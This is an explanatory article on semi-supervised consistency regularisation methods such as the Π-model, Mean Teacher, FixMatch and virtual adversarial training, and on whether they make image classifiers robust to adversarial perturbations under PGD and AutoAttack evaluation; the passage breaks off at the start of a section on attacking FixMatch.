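# The cluster assumption and the adversarial robustness of classifiers trained with consistency regularisation

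## What are the cluster assumption, consistency regularisation and adversarial robustness?

Consistency regularisation trains a machine-learning model to give the same output when its input or internal features are slightly disturbed. Researchers developed it mainly for semi-supervised learning, where a classifier learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Labels are expensive, especially when only a doctor or another expert can provide them, while unlabelled images are easy to collect. A consistency penalty needs no labels because it compares one output of the model with another.

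Consistency regularisation is usually justified by the cluster assumption, which holds that data form dense groups whose members share a label, so a decision boundary (the surface where a classifier switches from one class to another) should run through the sparse regions between the groups. Consistency training pushes the boundary towards those regions and away from the data. In principle, this should also help a classifier resist adversarial attacks, in which someone deliberately makes a slight change to an input to cause an error, because a slight change should not move an image across a distant boundary. But the designers of these methods aimed for accuracy with few labels, and of the methods described below, only virtual adversarial training includes an adversary in its training objective, so whether the others resist attacks has to be tested experimentally.

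### The cluster assumption

According to *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning* (2006), the opening chapter of a textbook, unlabelled data can improve a classifier only if what they reveal about $p(x)$, the distribution of inputs, carries information about $p(y \mid x)$, the distribution of labels given an input. Otherwise, they don't help and can even make the classifier worse.

The cluster assumption is that points in the same cluster probably belong to the same class. *Generalization Error Bounds in Semi-supervised Classification Under the Cluster Assumption* (Rigollet, 2007) credits the idea to Seeger (2000) and gives it a mathematical form under which a classifier's error falls quickly as labelled and unlabelled examples accumulate. The assumption also has a low-density form, in which the decision boundary should lie where data are sparse. *Semi-Supervised Classification by Low Density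 Separation* (Chapelle and Zien, 2005) centres on this form. The two forms are equivalent because a boundary through a dense region would split a cluster and put many points of different classes in the same cluster, which the assumption rules out.

The textbook chapter illustrates the low-density form with handwritten digits. An image exactly on the boundary between "0" and "1" would probably look like a very elongated zero, which people seldom write. This is a good reason to put the boundary there if the test images come from the same writers as the training images, but a weaker one if an attacker picks the test images, since the attacker can produce improbable ones on purpose.

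The cluster assumption allows one class to fill several separate clusters. Some later accounts obscure this point. For example, *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) adds a converse, that two points on either side of a sparse region must have different outputs. The 2006 chapter holds only that their outputs need not agree, which is the better version because both points may belong to the same class.

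The smoothness assumption is broader than the cluster assumption. In supervised learning, it is the assumption that nearby inputs should have similar outputs. The semi-supervised version applies this only in dense regions, so that similarity passes from neighbour to neighbour along any densely populated path. The cluster assumption is the special case of this version in which the outputs are classes. The manifold assumption is that high-dimensional data lie roughly on a surface of much lower dimension, which alone implies nothing about labels. *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), a survey of the theory, notes that the literature also uses the name "manifold assumption" for a different claim, in which closeness is measured along the surface and which is essentially equivalent to the cluster assumption.

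### Consistency regularisation

Most consistency methods minimise a sum of two terms. In a slightly generalised version of the notation that Grubišić, Oršić and Šegvić (2021), in *Revisiting Consistency for Semi-Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, use, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in \mathcal{D}_l}\big[L_s(f_\theta(x), y)\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x\in \mathcal{D}_u}\big[D\big(f_{\theta'}(x_1), f_\theta(x_2)\big)\big].$$

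The left-hand term is the ordinary classification loss on labelled data. In the right-hand term, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two versions of the same unlabelled input, $D$ measures how far apart the two predictions are, and $\alpha$ scales the penalty. The prediction $f_{\theta'}(x_1)$ is the target, and the weights $\theta'$ may be the current weights $\theta$ or another set. A model that gave every input the same output would make the penalty zero, and only the labelled term rules out that solution.

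A calculation from Athiwaratkun and colleagues, used in *Semi-supervised semantic segmentation needs strong, varied perturbations* (French, Laine and colleagues, 2019), connects consistency regularisation to the cluster assumption. Suppose $x_2$ is $x$ plus random Gaussian noise $\sigma n$. For small noise, the output changes by about $\sigma J n$, where $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. The expected squared change is about $\sigma^2 \lVert J \rVert_F^2$, the sum of the squared derivatives multiplied by $\sigma^2$. Minimising it flattens the function around the unlabelled points. The function still has to change somewhere between the classes, and this change adds least to the loss where few points lie.

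French and colleagues tried this on points in a plane. When there was a gap between the two classes, the learned boundary fell in the gap. When they spread the points uniformly, with no gap, the consistency loss did more harm than good because it also flattened the function across the true boundary. The consistency loss therefore relies on a gap already in the data. Models that label individual pixels may have to learn from data without such a gap.

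Consistency regularisation methods differ in what they disturb and where the target comes from. *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Laine and Aila, 2016) introduced the Π-model, which passes every training image through the same network twice. Each pass uses new random shifts, new noise and new dropout, which switches off random units in the network. The penalty is the mean squared difference between the two outputs. Its weight starts at zero and rises over the first 80 passes through the data, and Laine and Aila found that a faster rise could trap the network in a degenerate solution with no meaningful classes. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32 colour images in ten classes, the Π-model cut the error rate with 4,000 labels from 34.85% to 12.36%.

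The Π-model's target is only as good as a single noisy pass through a half-trained network. Mean Teacher, which Tarvainen and Valpola (2017) proposed in *Mean teachers are better role models*, takes the target from a second copy of the network, the teacher, whose weights are a running average of the trained network's weights:

$$\theta'_t = \alpha_{\text{avg}}\, \theta'_{t-1} + (1 - \alpha_{\text{avg}})\, \theta_t.$$

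They set $\alpha_{\text{avg}}$ to 0.99 early in training and 0.999 later, so that the worst early weights quickly lose their influence on the teacher. In their own runs on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the error was 20.66% with labelled data alone, 13.20% with the Π-model and 12.31% with Mean Teacher. Their labels-only baseline is far better than Laine and Aila's, so the apparent size of the gain depends a good deal on the baseline.

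FixMatch combines consistency with pseudo-labels, which are labels that a model assigns to unlabelled examples for use in training. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, make a weakly altered version of each unlabelled image by flipping it at random and shifting it by up to 12.5%. If the model gives some class a probability of at least 0.95 on that version, the class becomes the pseudo-label; otherwise the image contributes nothing at that step. The model then trains to predict the pseudo-label from a strongly altered version of the same image, with heavy random distortions and a blanked-out patch. In symbols, with $q = f_\theta(\text{weak}(u))$, pseudo-label $\hat q = \arg\max q$ and threshold $\tau = 0.95$, the unlabelled loss is the average over images $u$ of

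$$\mathbb{1}\big[\max(q) \ge \tau\big]\; H\big(\hat{q},\, f_\theta(\text{strong}(u))\big),$$

where $H$ is cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. Early in training few images pass the threshold, so the unlabelled data gain influence only as the model gains confidence.

| Method | Disturbance to the trained network's pass | Target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Π-model | Random shifts, noise, dropout | Same network, another random pass |
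| Mean Teacher | Random shifts, noise, dropout | Averaged-weight teacher, another random pass |
| FixMatch | Strong random distortions | Confident pseudo-label from a weakly altered image |
| Virtual adversarial training | Small perturbation that most changes the prediction | Same network on the undisturbed image |

Sohn and colleagues compared several methods in one codebase on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels. The Π-model misclassified 54.26% of test images, Mean Teacher 32.32% and FixMatch 5.07%. With 40 labels, four per class, FixMatch's better variant misclassified 11.39%.

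Most of the disturbances in the table act on pixels, so these methods are examples of input-space consistency. A network can be divided into an encoder, which turns an image into a list of learned features, and a head, which turns those features into a prediction. Feature-space consistency methods disturb the features or make the features themselves agree. The two categories overlap, since the Π-model and Mean Teacher also use dropout, which disturbs hidden units.

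### Attacks and budgets

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give a definition of an adversarial example that most of the field would accept. Take an image $x$ that a classifier $g$ correctly assigns to class $c$, with pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Another image $z$ is adversarial for $x$ if

$$\arg\max_k\, g_k(z) \ne c, \qquad \lVert z - x \rVert \le \varepsilon, \qquad z \in [0,1]^d.$$

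The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is meaningful only when the norm is specified. For a perturbation $\delta = z - x$, the L∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single value, $\max_i |\delta_i|$, and the L2 norm is the straight-line distance between $x$ and $z$, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$.

A common L∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031. Digital images usually store each pixel's red, green and blue values as brightness levels from 0 to 255, so this budget lets an attacker change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image at once, each by at most 8 levels up or down. An L2 budget of $\varepsilon = 0.5$ lets an attacker move a single value by half the brightness range and leave the rest unchanged, or move every value by a little over 2 levels. Results under one norm are therefore a poor guide to results under the other.

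Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation budget. It is an upper bound on the model's true robustness, because a stronger attack might succeed where the chosen one failed.

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random perturbation within the budget and repeats the step

$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big[\delta^{(t)} + \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\delta^{(t)}), y)\big)\Big].$$

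The gradient $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$ measures how the loss for the true label $y$ changes with each pixel value. The attack moves every value by $\eta$ in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ clips any value that is more than $\varepsilon$ from its clean value. PGD-20 takes 20 such steps. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$ from the clean image.

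PGD needs useful gradients, which some models lack. A model with gradient masking appears robust only because its gradients do not lead the attack to nearby adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Adapted attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. The paper also lists warning signs: a one-step attack beats an iterated one, an attack without access to gradients beats one with access, or an attack with an unlimited budget fails to reach 100% success. Gradient masking still misleads researchers. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports that two existing tests would have exposed it in a recent defence. One of these tests is a simple plot of the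 loss around an image, which was full of spikes for this defence.

Gradient masking can also arise in models that weren't designed to hide their gradients. When a classifier puts nearly all its probability on one class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks towards zero, and rounding can make it exactly zero. Croce and Hein showed this on a published CIFAR-10 model by dividing its raw scores by a constant, which made PGD far more effective without changing any of the model's decisions. This is especially relevant to semi-supervised models, because FixMatch trains on hard pseudo-labels and so rewards near-certain predictions. If such a model has high accuracy under PGD, the result deserves some suspicion until a different attack confirms it.

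Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to test adversarial robustness. It runs four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that doesn't change when the model's scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, also uses gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead queries the model up to 5,000 times per image. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on over 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than 10%. They present AutoAttack as a minimum test, and later attacks could lower the figures further.

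### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to train on the attacks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

Each training step uses PGD to attack the current model, which approximates the inner maximum, and then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. Their CIFAR-10 model kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attack. Athalye and colleagues tested the approach at a budget of 0.031 and measured 47% accuracy. They saw no sign of gradient masking, unlike in most of the defences they studied.

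Adversarial training and the Π-model both train on perturbed inputs. Adversarial training searches for the worst perturbation and compares the model's output with the true label, while the Π-model perturbs the input at random and compares the output with another of the model's own outputs for the same input. Some methods combine adversarial training with consistency regularisation. Ye, Kannan and Prasanna (2024), in *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation*, describe methods that take pseudo-labels from an ordinary semi-supervised model such as FixMatch, attack the unlabelled images, and penalise any difference between predictions on the clean and attacked versions. That penalty is a consistency loss with adversarially chosen perturbations. If such a hybrid is robust, its robustness may come mainly from the attacks used in training, with little contribution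 from consistency itself.

### Random disturbances and the worst case

Much of the confusion about consistency and robustness comes from conflating accuracy on clean data, stability under random perturbation and stability under the worst perturbation. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Stability means that the prediction doesn't change under perturbation, whether or not it is correct. A classifier that labels every image "cat" is perfectly stable under any attack but classifies only a tenth of CIFAR-10 correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly both unaltered and under every perturbation within the allowed size.

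A classifier can be much less stable under worst-case perturbations than under random ones of the same size. If an output score is approximately linear near an image, with gradient $g$, then a perturbation of L2 length $r$ along the gradient changes the score by $r\lVert g\rVert$. A perturbation of the same length in a random direction typically changes it by only $r\lVert g\rVert/\sqrt{d}$, because in $d$ dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one. For a CIFAR-10 image, $\sqrt{d} = \sqrt{3072}$, which is about 55. Training can therefore make a model almost insensitive to random noise while a perturbation of the same length along the gradient still changes the score about 55 times as much.

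Real networks behave in roughly this way. Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, observes that neural networks usually change their output only slightly under a small perturbation and that training on augmented data reinforces this, but that adversarial examples still exist. They came as a surprise because networks are usually stable under small perturbations. Mądry and colleagues mapped the loss around individual images and found that the points PGD reached had far higher loss than random points within the same budget, and that the loss stayed high along the straight lines between them.

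Stronger augmentation may not close the gap. The distortions in FixMatch change many pixels by much more than 8 levels, so they are larger per pixel than the attacks. But they are limited to a short list of shifts, colour changes and blanked patches, and an attacker can perturb the image in other directions. Virtual adversarial training, unlike the other methods, searches for the small perturbation to which the model's prediction is most sensitive. Before seeing test results, it is therefore the most likely of the four methods in the table to protect against attack, if any of them does.

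## How does virtual adversarial training work?

Virtual adversarial training (VAT) is a form of adversarial training that works without labels. It looks for the small perturbation that most changes the model's own prediction, right or wrong, and then trains the model to change its prediction less. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda et al., 2015) introduced the method. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda et al., 2017) compared it with training on random noise, combined it with an entropy minimisation penalty and ran a first test of its robustness. The search for the perturbation takes very little computation, but the shortcuts that make this possible also make VAT's adversary weaker than PGD.

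### The loss

Let $p(y \mid x, \theta)$ be the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ gives to class $y$ for input $x$. VAT compares two predictions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

which is zero when $p$ and $q$ agree and positive otherwise. For each input, labelled or not, the penalty is

$$D\big(p(\cdot \mid x, \hat\theta) \,\big\|\, p(\cdot \mid x + r_{\text{vadv}}, \theta)\big), \qquad r_{\text{vadv}} = \arg\max_{\lVert r \rVert_2 \le \varepsilon} D\big(p(\cdot \mid x, \hat\theta) \,\big\|\, p(\cdot \mid x + r, \hat\theta)\big).$$

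$\hat\theta$ stands for the current weights, treated as constants, so the prediction on the clean input is a fixed target and the penalty's gradient passes only through the prediction for the perturbed input. This target serves as a "virtual" label in place of the missing one. The full objective is the usual classification loss on the labelled inputs plus $\alpha$ times the average penalty over all inputs. In their benchmark experiments, Miyato and colleagues kept $\alpha = 1$ and tuned only $\varepsilon$.

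VAT uses the model's own prediction as the target, so it can spread the model's errors to nearby inputs. If the model classifies an image of a cat as a dog, VAT trains it to classify the surrounding images as dogs too.

### Finding the perturbation

The simplest approach would be to copy the fast gradient sign method: compute the gradient of the divergence at the clean image and take one step along it. This fails because the gradient there is always zero. The divergence can't be negative and equals zero at $r = 0$, so the clean image is a minimum. A direct calculation gives the same answer:

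$$\nabla_r D \,\big|_{r=0} = -\sum_y p(y \mid x)\, \frac{\nabla_x p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)} = -\nabla_x \sum_y p(y \mid x) = 0,$$

since the probabilities always sum to 1. Adversarial training avoids this problem because it compares the prediction with the true label, and the two rarely agree exactly.

With no first-order term, the leading term for small $r$ is the second-order one:

$$D(r) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^\top H r,$$

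where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the divergence at $r = 0$. Abbas, Kivinen and Raiko (2016), in *Understanding Regularization by Virtual Adversarial Training, Ladder Networks and Others*, identify it as a Fisher information matrix, which can be written as

$$H = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, g_y g_y^\top, \qquad g_y = \nabla_x \log p(y \mid x).$$

The matrix $H$ has no negative eigenvalues. Let its eigenvalues be $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$, with unit eigenvectors $u_1, u_2, \dots$, and let $r = \sum_i c_i u_i$. Then $r^\top H r = \sum_i \lambda_i c_i^2$. For a fixed length of $r$, this sum is largest when $r$ is parallel to $u_1$, so the perturbation is approximately $\pm\varepsilon u_1$ and the penalty is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2\lambda_1$.

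Computing $u_1$ directly would be too slow. For one CIFAR-10 image, $H$ is a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix, and the time to find its eigenvectors grows with the cube of its width. VAT uses power iteration instead. It starts from a random unit vector $d$ and replaces it with $Hd$, rescaled to length 1. Each multiplication by $H$ scales the part of $d$ along $u_i$ by a factor $\lambda_i$, so the part along $u_1$ comes to dominate unless $d$ started perpendicular to $u_1$.

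Power iteration needs only the product $Hd$, which a finite difference of gradients supplies:

$$Hd \approx \frac{\nabla_r D\,|_{r = \xi d} - \nabla_r D\,|_{r=0}}{\xi} = \frac{\nabla_r D\,|_{r=\xi d}}{\xi}.$$

The second gradient drops out because it is zero. Miyato and colleagues set $\xi = 10^{-6}$. In effect, the method moves the image a tiny distance in a random direction so that the gradient is no longer exactly zero, then follows that gradient.

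With one power iteration, a training step goes as follows:

1. Compute the prediction on the clean input and hold it fixed.
2. Draw a random unit vector $d$ and compute $g$, the gradient of the divergence with respect to $r$ at $r = \xi d$.
3. Set $r_{\text{vadv}} = \varepsilon\, g / \lVert g \rVert_2$.
4. Compute the divergence between the fixed prediction and the prediction on $x + r_{\text{vadv}}$, and take its gradient with respect to the weights.

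The quadratic approximation serves only to choose the direction. The loss in step 4 is the true divergence at the perturbed input.

Step 4 also treats $r_{\text{vadv}}$ as a constant, although it depends on the weights. In 2015 Miyato and colleagues tried including this dependence and found its gradient so volatile that the penalty no longer regularised effectively. Ignoring the dependence gave better test performance.

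Each power iteration takes one backward pass through the network, and the penalty and the classification loss take one each. With one iteration, training therefore takes three backward passes, or at most about three times the computation of ordinary training. *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2019) measured only 1.37 times the training time per epoch on CIFAR-10. PGD-20, by comparison, needs 20 gradient steps to build one attack.

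In a ten-class problem, $H$ has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues, because the ten vectors $g_y$, weighted by their probabilities, sum to zero. A random vector in 3,072 dimensions has on average about 99.7% of its squared length in directions that $H$ maps to zero, and the first iteration removes all of that by multiplying the vector by $H$. Miyato and colleagues saw no gain from further iterations and inferred that $\lambda_1$ was much larger than $\lambda_2$ in their networks, but they warn that other models and datasets may differ.

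### A two-class example

Logistic regression, the simplest probabilistic classifier, lets us work all of this out by hand. It gives class 1 the probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-(w^\top x + b)})$. The two gradients are $g_1 = (1-p)\,w$ and $g_0 = -p\,w$, so

$$H = p(1-p)^2\, ww^\top + (1-p)p^2\, ww^\top = p(1-p)\, ww^\top.$$

Its only non-zero eigenvalue is $p(1-p)\lVert w \rVert^2$, with eigenvector $w / \lVert w \rVert$, the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary. The approximate penalty is

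$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^2\, p(1-p)\, \lVert w \rVert^2,$$

a formula that also appears in the 2015 paper. With $\lVert w \rVert = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$ it reduces to $0.5\,p(1-p)$. The table compares this approximation with the exact divergence for a step of length 0.5 towards the boundary and for one away from it.

| Probability $p$ | Distance to boundary | Approximate penalty | Exact, towards boundary | Exact, away from boundary |
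| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 0.045 | 0.059 | 0.035 |
| 0.99 | 2.30 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.004 |

The penalty on a point at the decision boundary is about 25 times the penalty on a point that the model classifies with 99% confidence, so VAT acts mainly on uncertain points.

A low penalty doesn't necessarily mean that the boundary is far away. Tripling $w$ and $b$ leaves the boundary where it was, so an attacker needs the same perturbation as before, but the approximate penalty on the point in the last row falls from 0.005 to about 0.000005 because the model has become more confident. For points close to the boundary, tripling the weights raises the penalty, so VAT does discourage a steep boundary next to the data. But a steep boundary a little more than $\varepsilon$ away adds almost nothing to the penalty.

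The last two columns of the table show a second weakness. In the quadratic approximation, $u_1$ and $-u_1$ are equally good, but at a confident point the step towards the boundary changes the prediction nearly twice as much as the step away from it. Kim and colleagues prove that for small $\varepsilon$ the true maximum in this two-class model always lies towards the boundary. Power iteration doesn't distinguish between the two directions. In the example, its answer has the sign of $w^\top d$, which is equally likely to be positive or negative, and further iterations never reverse it. Half the time, then, the "adversarial" perturbation pushes the point deeper into its own class, which no real attacker would do. The penalty is still useful in those cases because it flattens the function along that line.

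Kim and colleagues fix this by trying both signs of the perturbation and keeping the one that gives the larger divergence. Their full method also trains on artificial points near the boundary, so its results don't show how much choosing the sign helps. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the full method reached 85.31% accuracy, compared with 85.13% for the published version of VAT.

### How the boundary moves

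VAT pushes a boundary out of a cluster because points on the boundary add more to the penalty than points the model classifies confidently. With the same numbers, 100 unlabelled points on the boundary add about 12.5 to the total, but only about 0.5 if the boundary moves until the model classifies them all with 99% confidence. A boundary in a sparse region has few points close to it, so the total is small. The labelled examples determine which class each side of the boundary gets.

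Miyato and colleagues observed this in two dimensions by training a network with one hidden layer of 50 units on eight labelled points and 1,000 unlabelled ones. At the start, all the points had a similar influence on the classifier. After ten updates, the boundary still ran over the data and split points in the same cluster, and the penalty was high along the boundary. As training continued, the points with high penalties took on the labels of nearby labelled points, and the boundary moved away from the data. Miyato and colleagues compare this to label propagation, an older method that passes labels from each point to its neighbours.

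In their 2015 experiments, Miyato and colleagues used only 16 labelled points, drawn from two interlocking half-moons or two circles and embedded in 100 dimensions. Without regularisation, or with a standard penalty on large weights, the network learned clearly wrong boundaries. Random perturbation worked only on the moons, and dropout only on the circles. Only adversarial training and VAT produced the intended boundary in both cases. The researchers also warned that smoothness alone doesn't ensure a good boundary, since other methods can make a model just as smooth but less accurate.

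Kim and colleagues analyse the connection to the cluster assumption theoretically. They consider an idealised learner that keeps only the classifiers whose decisions don't change anywhere within distance $\varepsilon$ of the regions where one class clearly predominates. From these it picks the one with the fewest errors on the labelled data. Suppose that little of the data falls outside the clear regions and that $\varepsilon$ is smaller than the distance from those regions to the true boundary. Then the probability that the learner classifies the clear regions less accurately than the best possible classifier shrinks exponentially as the number of labelled examples grows. In the proof, the learner's boundary stays at least $\varepsilon$ away from the clear regions, so it would also resist every attack smaller than $\varepsilon$ on points in them. The proof doesn't cover VAT's two approximations,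 which are to check one approximate direction instead of all directions and to use a smooth divergence instead of a yes-or-no decision.

VAT can fail if $\varepsilon$ is too small or too large. Suzuki and Sato (2020), in *Adversarial Transformations for Semi-Supervised Learning*, point out that VAT doesn't directly link the predictions for two points of the same class that are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, while a large $\varepsilon$ can move a point across the true boundary. They show both failures on half-moons with ten labelled and 30 unlabelled points each. With a small $\varepsilon$, the learned boundary cut through a moon. With a larger one, the perturbations reached the other moon and the penalty could no longer make the predictions consistent. When unlabelled points are plentiful, as in the demonstration with 1,000 of them, chains of close neighbours can link distant points of the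 same class. Photographs are much sparser in pixel space, which is one reason to try the same search on hidden features, as some later methods do.

### What entropy minimisation adds

For their best results, Miyato and colleagues added a second penalty on unlabelled data, the average entropy of the predictions:

$$-\frac{1}{N} \sum_x \sum_y p(y \mid x, \theta) \log p(y \mid x, \theta).$$

Entropy measures uncertainty. For two classes it is 0.69 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.06 at $p = 0.99$, so minimising it pushes the model towards confident predictions on every training image. Grandvalet and Bengio proposed this in 2004 in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*. Like VAT, entropy minimisation favours a boundary in a sparse region, because predictions are uncertain near the boundary, and it depends on the cluster assumption in the same way. Grandvalet and Bengio tested it on a dataset in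 which the true boundary cut through the middle of two clusters. When they tuned the weight of the penalty on held-out data, the best weight was close to zero, and the method did about as well as training on the labelled data alone.

Even with entropy minimisation, a flexible network can change its prediction abruptly right beside a training point, because the entropy is measured only at the training points themselves. Grandvalet and Bengio recognised this problem with "wiggly" functions and added a smoothness constraint. VAT provides such a constraint. A model could keep VAT's penalty low by giving nearly the same uncertain prediction everywhere, but entropy minimisation rules this out.

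Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018), in *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, measured how much VAT contributes to the pair of penalties. They trained models on labelled images of one kind and unlabelled images of another, then tested accuracy on the second kind. When the labelled images were handwritten digits and the unlabelled ones were photographs of house numbers, accuracy was 76.5% with both penalties and 68.6% without VAT. In six of their seven tasks, the most accurate model used both penalties.

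Combining virtual adversarial training with entropy minimisation is less reassuring for robustness because entropy minimisation makes predictions nearly certain. This creates the same risk of gradient masking as FixMatch's hard pseudo-labels.

### Random noise and the worst direction

If we skip the power iteration and use the random vector $d$ itself, scaled to length $\varepsilon$, VAT becomes what Miyato and colleagues call random perturbation training. This is close to the Π-model with Gaussian noise. The average of $\tfrac{1}{2} r^\top H r$ over all directions in $n$ dimensions is

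$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2n} \sum_i \lambda_i,$$

while VAT's penalty is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2 \lambda_1$. As Abbas and colleagues put it, random noise penalises the sum of the eigenvalues and VAT penalises the largest one.

The logistic example has only one non-zero eigenvalue, so the two penalties differ only by the factor $n$. For an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the random penalty is 3,072 times smaller, which is the square of the factor of 55 between the effects of random and worst-case perturbations on a score. A larger $\alpha$ could make up for this on average.

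With several eigenvalues, a larger $\alpha$ is no longer enough to make random noise match VAT. Suppose that the eigenvalues are 9, 0 and 0 at one image and 3, 3 and 3 at another. Random noise penalises both images equally because their eigenvalues have the same sum, while VAT penalises the first image three times as much. Penalising the largest eigenvalue is better for robustness, because an attacker can do more damage at the first image with a perturbation of a given size.

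VAT's advantage over random perturbation can't be entirely explained by its less noisy training steps, and the choice of direction seems to matter in its own right. Random perturbation gives noisier steps because each random vector points somewhere different. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Miyato and colleagues found that the relative noise in the penalty's gradient was up to three times as large with random perturbations as with VAT. They cancelled this difference by averaging over nine random perturbations per step and gave the random method its best value of $\alpha$, which was 7. The random method still did worse than VAT with $\alpha = 1$, and the model it produced was more sensitive to virtual adversarial perturbations.

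### Accuracy with few labels

VAT was among the strongest semi-supervised methods of 2017. The table lists test error rates from Miyato and colleagues, and the two methods in each row use the same network. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | Labels | Random perturbation | VAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 100 | 6.81% | 1.36% |
| SVHN | 1,000 | 8.41% | 6.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 18.56% | 14.87% |

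A larger network lowered the CIFAR-10 error to 14.18%. Extra power iterations did not reduce it further, with errors of 14.19% for two iterations and 14.25% for four. Entropy minimisation lowered the error to 13.15%, and random flips and shifts of the training images lowered it further to 10.55%. With flips and shifts but no entropy minimisation, VAT's error was 11.36%, one percentage point below the Π-model's.

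These results are sensitive to training details. Terjék (2019), in *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with the larger network but a constant learning rate, and got an error of 17.54%. The figures are now mainly of historical interest, since FixMatch did much better with far fewer labels. They were also all measured on clean images, so they don't show how VAT performs under attack.

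### The original robustness test

Miyato and colleagues briefly tested classifiers on altered pictures. They trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one with VAT and one without. They used each network to make a virtual adversarial example from each picture, then tested both networks on both examples. They repeated this for perturbations of many sizes, measured in the L2 norm, and plotted each network's error rate.

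Alterations of size about 0.1 left the pictures looking almost identical to the originals. At about 1, a person could only just recognise them. Between these sizes, the network trained with VAT made far fewer mistakes than the other network, both on examples made from its own gradients and on those made from the other network's.

This is evidence that VAT achieves its training objective, but it is weak evidence of robustness to attack, because the test used the same kind of perturbation as the training. That perturbation maximises the change in the prediction without regard to the true label, and its sign may be wrong. The examples made from the other network are even weaker attacks, because they use no information about the network under test. A modern white-box evaluation, in which the attacker has full access to the model, would run PGD for many steps against the true label, followed by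 AutoAttack. Later researchers have run iterative attacks on similarly trained models, and their results give better evidence about robustness.

The search is also least accurate at the perturbation sizes that matter most, because it measures the curvature at the clean image and then moves the full distance $\varepsilon$ in one step, however much the function bends on the way. Terjék uses the same search for a more general smoothness penalty and calls it "crude and cheap". For CIFAR-10, the value of $\varepsilon$ that gave the best accuracy was large enough to produce images that Miyato and colleagues describe as "on the verge of total corruption".

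We also can't compare the sizes in this test with today's perturbation budgets. On the usual 0-to-1 scale, an L2 perturbation of length 1 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image moves each value by less than 5 brightness levels. People would barely notice that, yet a perturbation of size 1 in this test nearly ruined the picture. This is probably because Miyato and colleagues whitened their CIFAR-10 images, which removes correlations between pixels and changes all the distances.

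The attack seems to have been weak even against the undefended network, which kept its original label much more often than the VAT network did when the perturbations were large enough to ruin the image. Miyato and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the VAT network behaves more naturally, but an attack that still fails with very large perturbations is one of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs. A plausible explanation, from Kim and colleagues, is that in a network trained without VAT, the search tends to follow small local fluctuations in the class probabilities. When they took long steps in the directions it found on MNIST, the digits still looked like the originals, whereas the same procedure on a VAT-trained network produced mixtures of two digits. If the same thing happened on CIFAR-10, the test probably overstated the undefended network's robustness as well, and the true gap between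 the two networks could be larger or smaller than the one Miyato and colleagues plotted.

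## Does consistency on inputs make a classifier robust?

Consistency on inputs makes an ordinary classifier robust only if training searches hard for the perturbations that change its predictions most. FixMatch, which uses random distortions, has almost no resistance to attack. A very similar penalty does make a classifier robust when the search is strong, although several methods of this kind turned out to be much less robust than they looked in their first tests.

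### FixMatch under attack

Ye and colleagues attacked FixMatch models on CIFAR-10, SVHN and CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. They used 4,000 labels to train FixMatch on each CIFAR dataset and 1,000 on SVHN, and limited the attacks to an L∞ budget of 8/255. For comparison, they used FixMatch's pseudo-labels in robust self-training, which trains a new network with an adversarial penalty.

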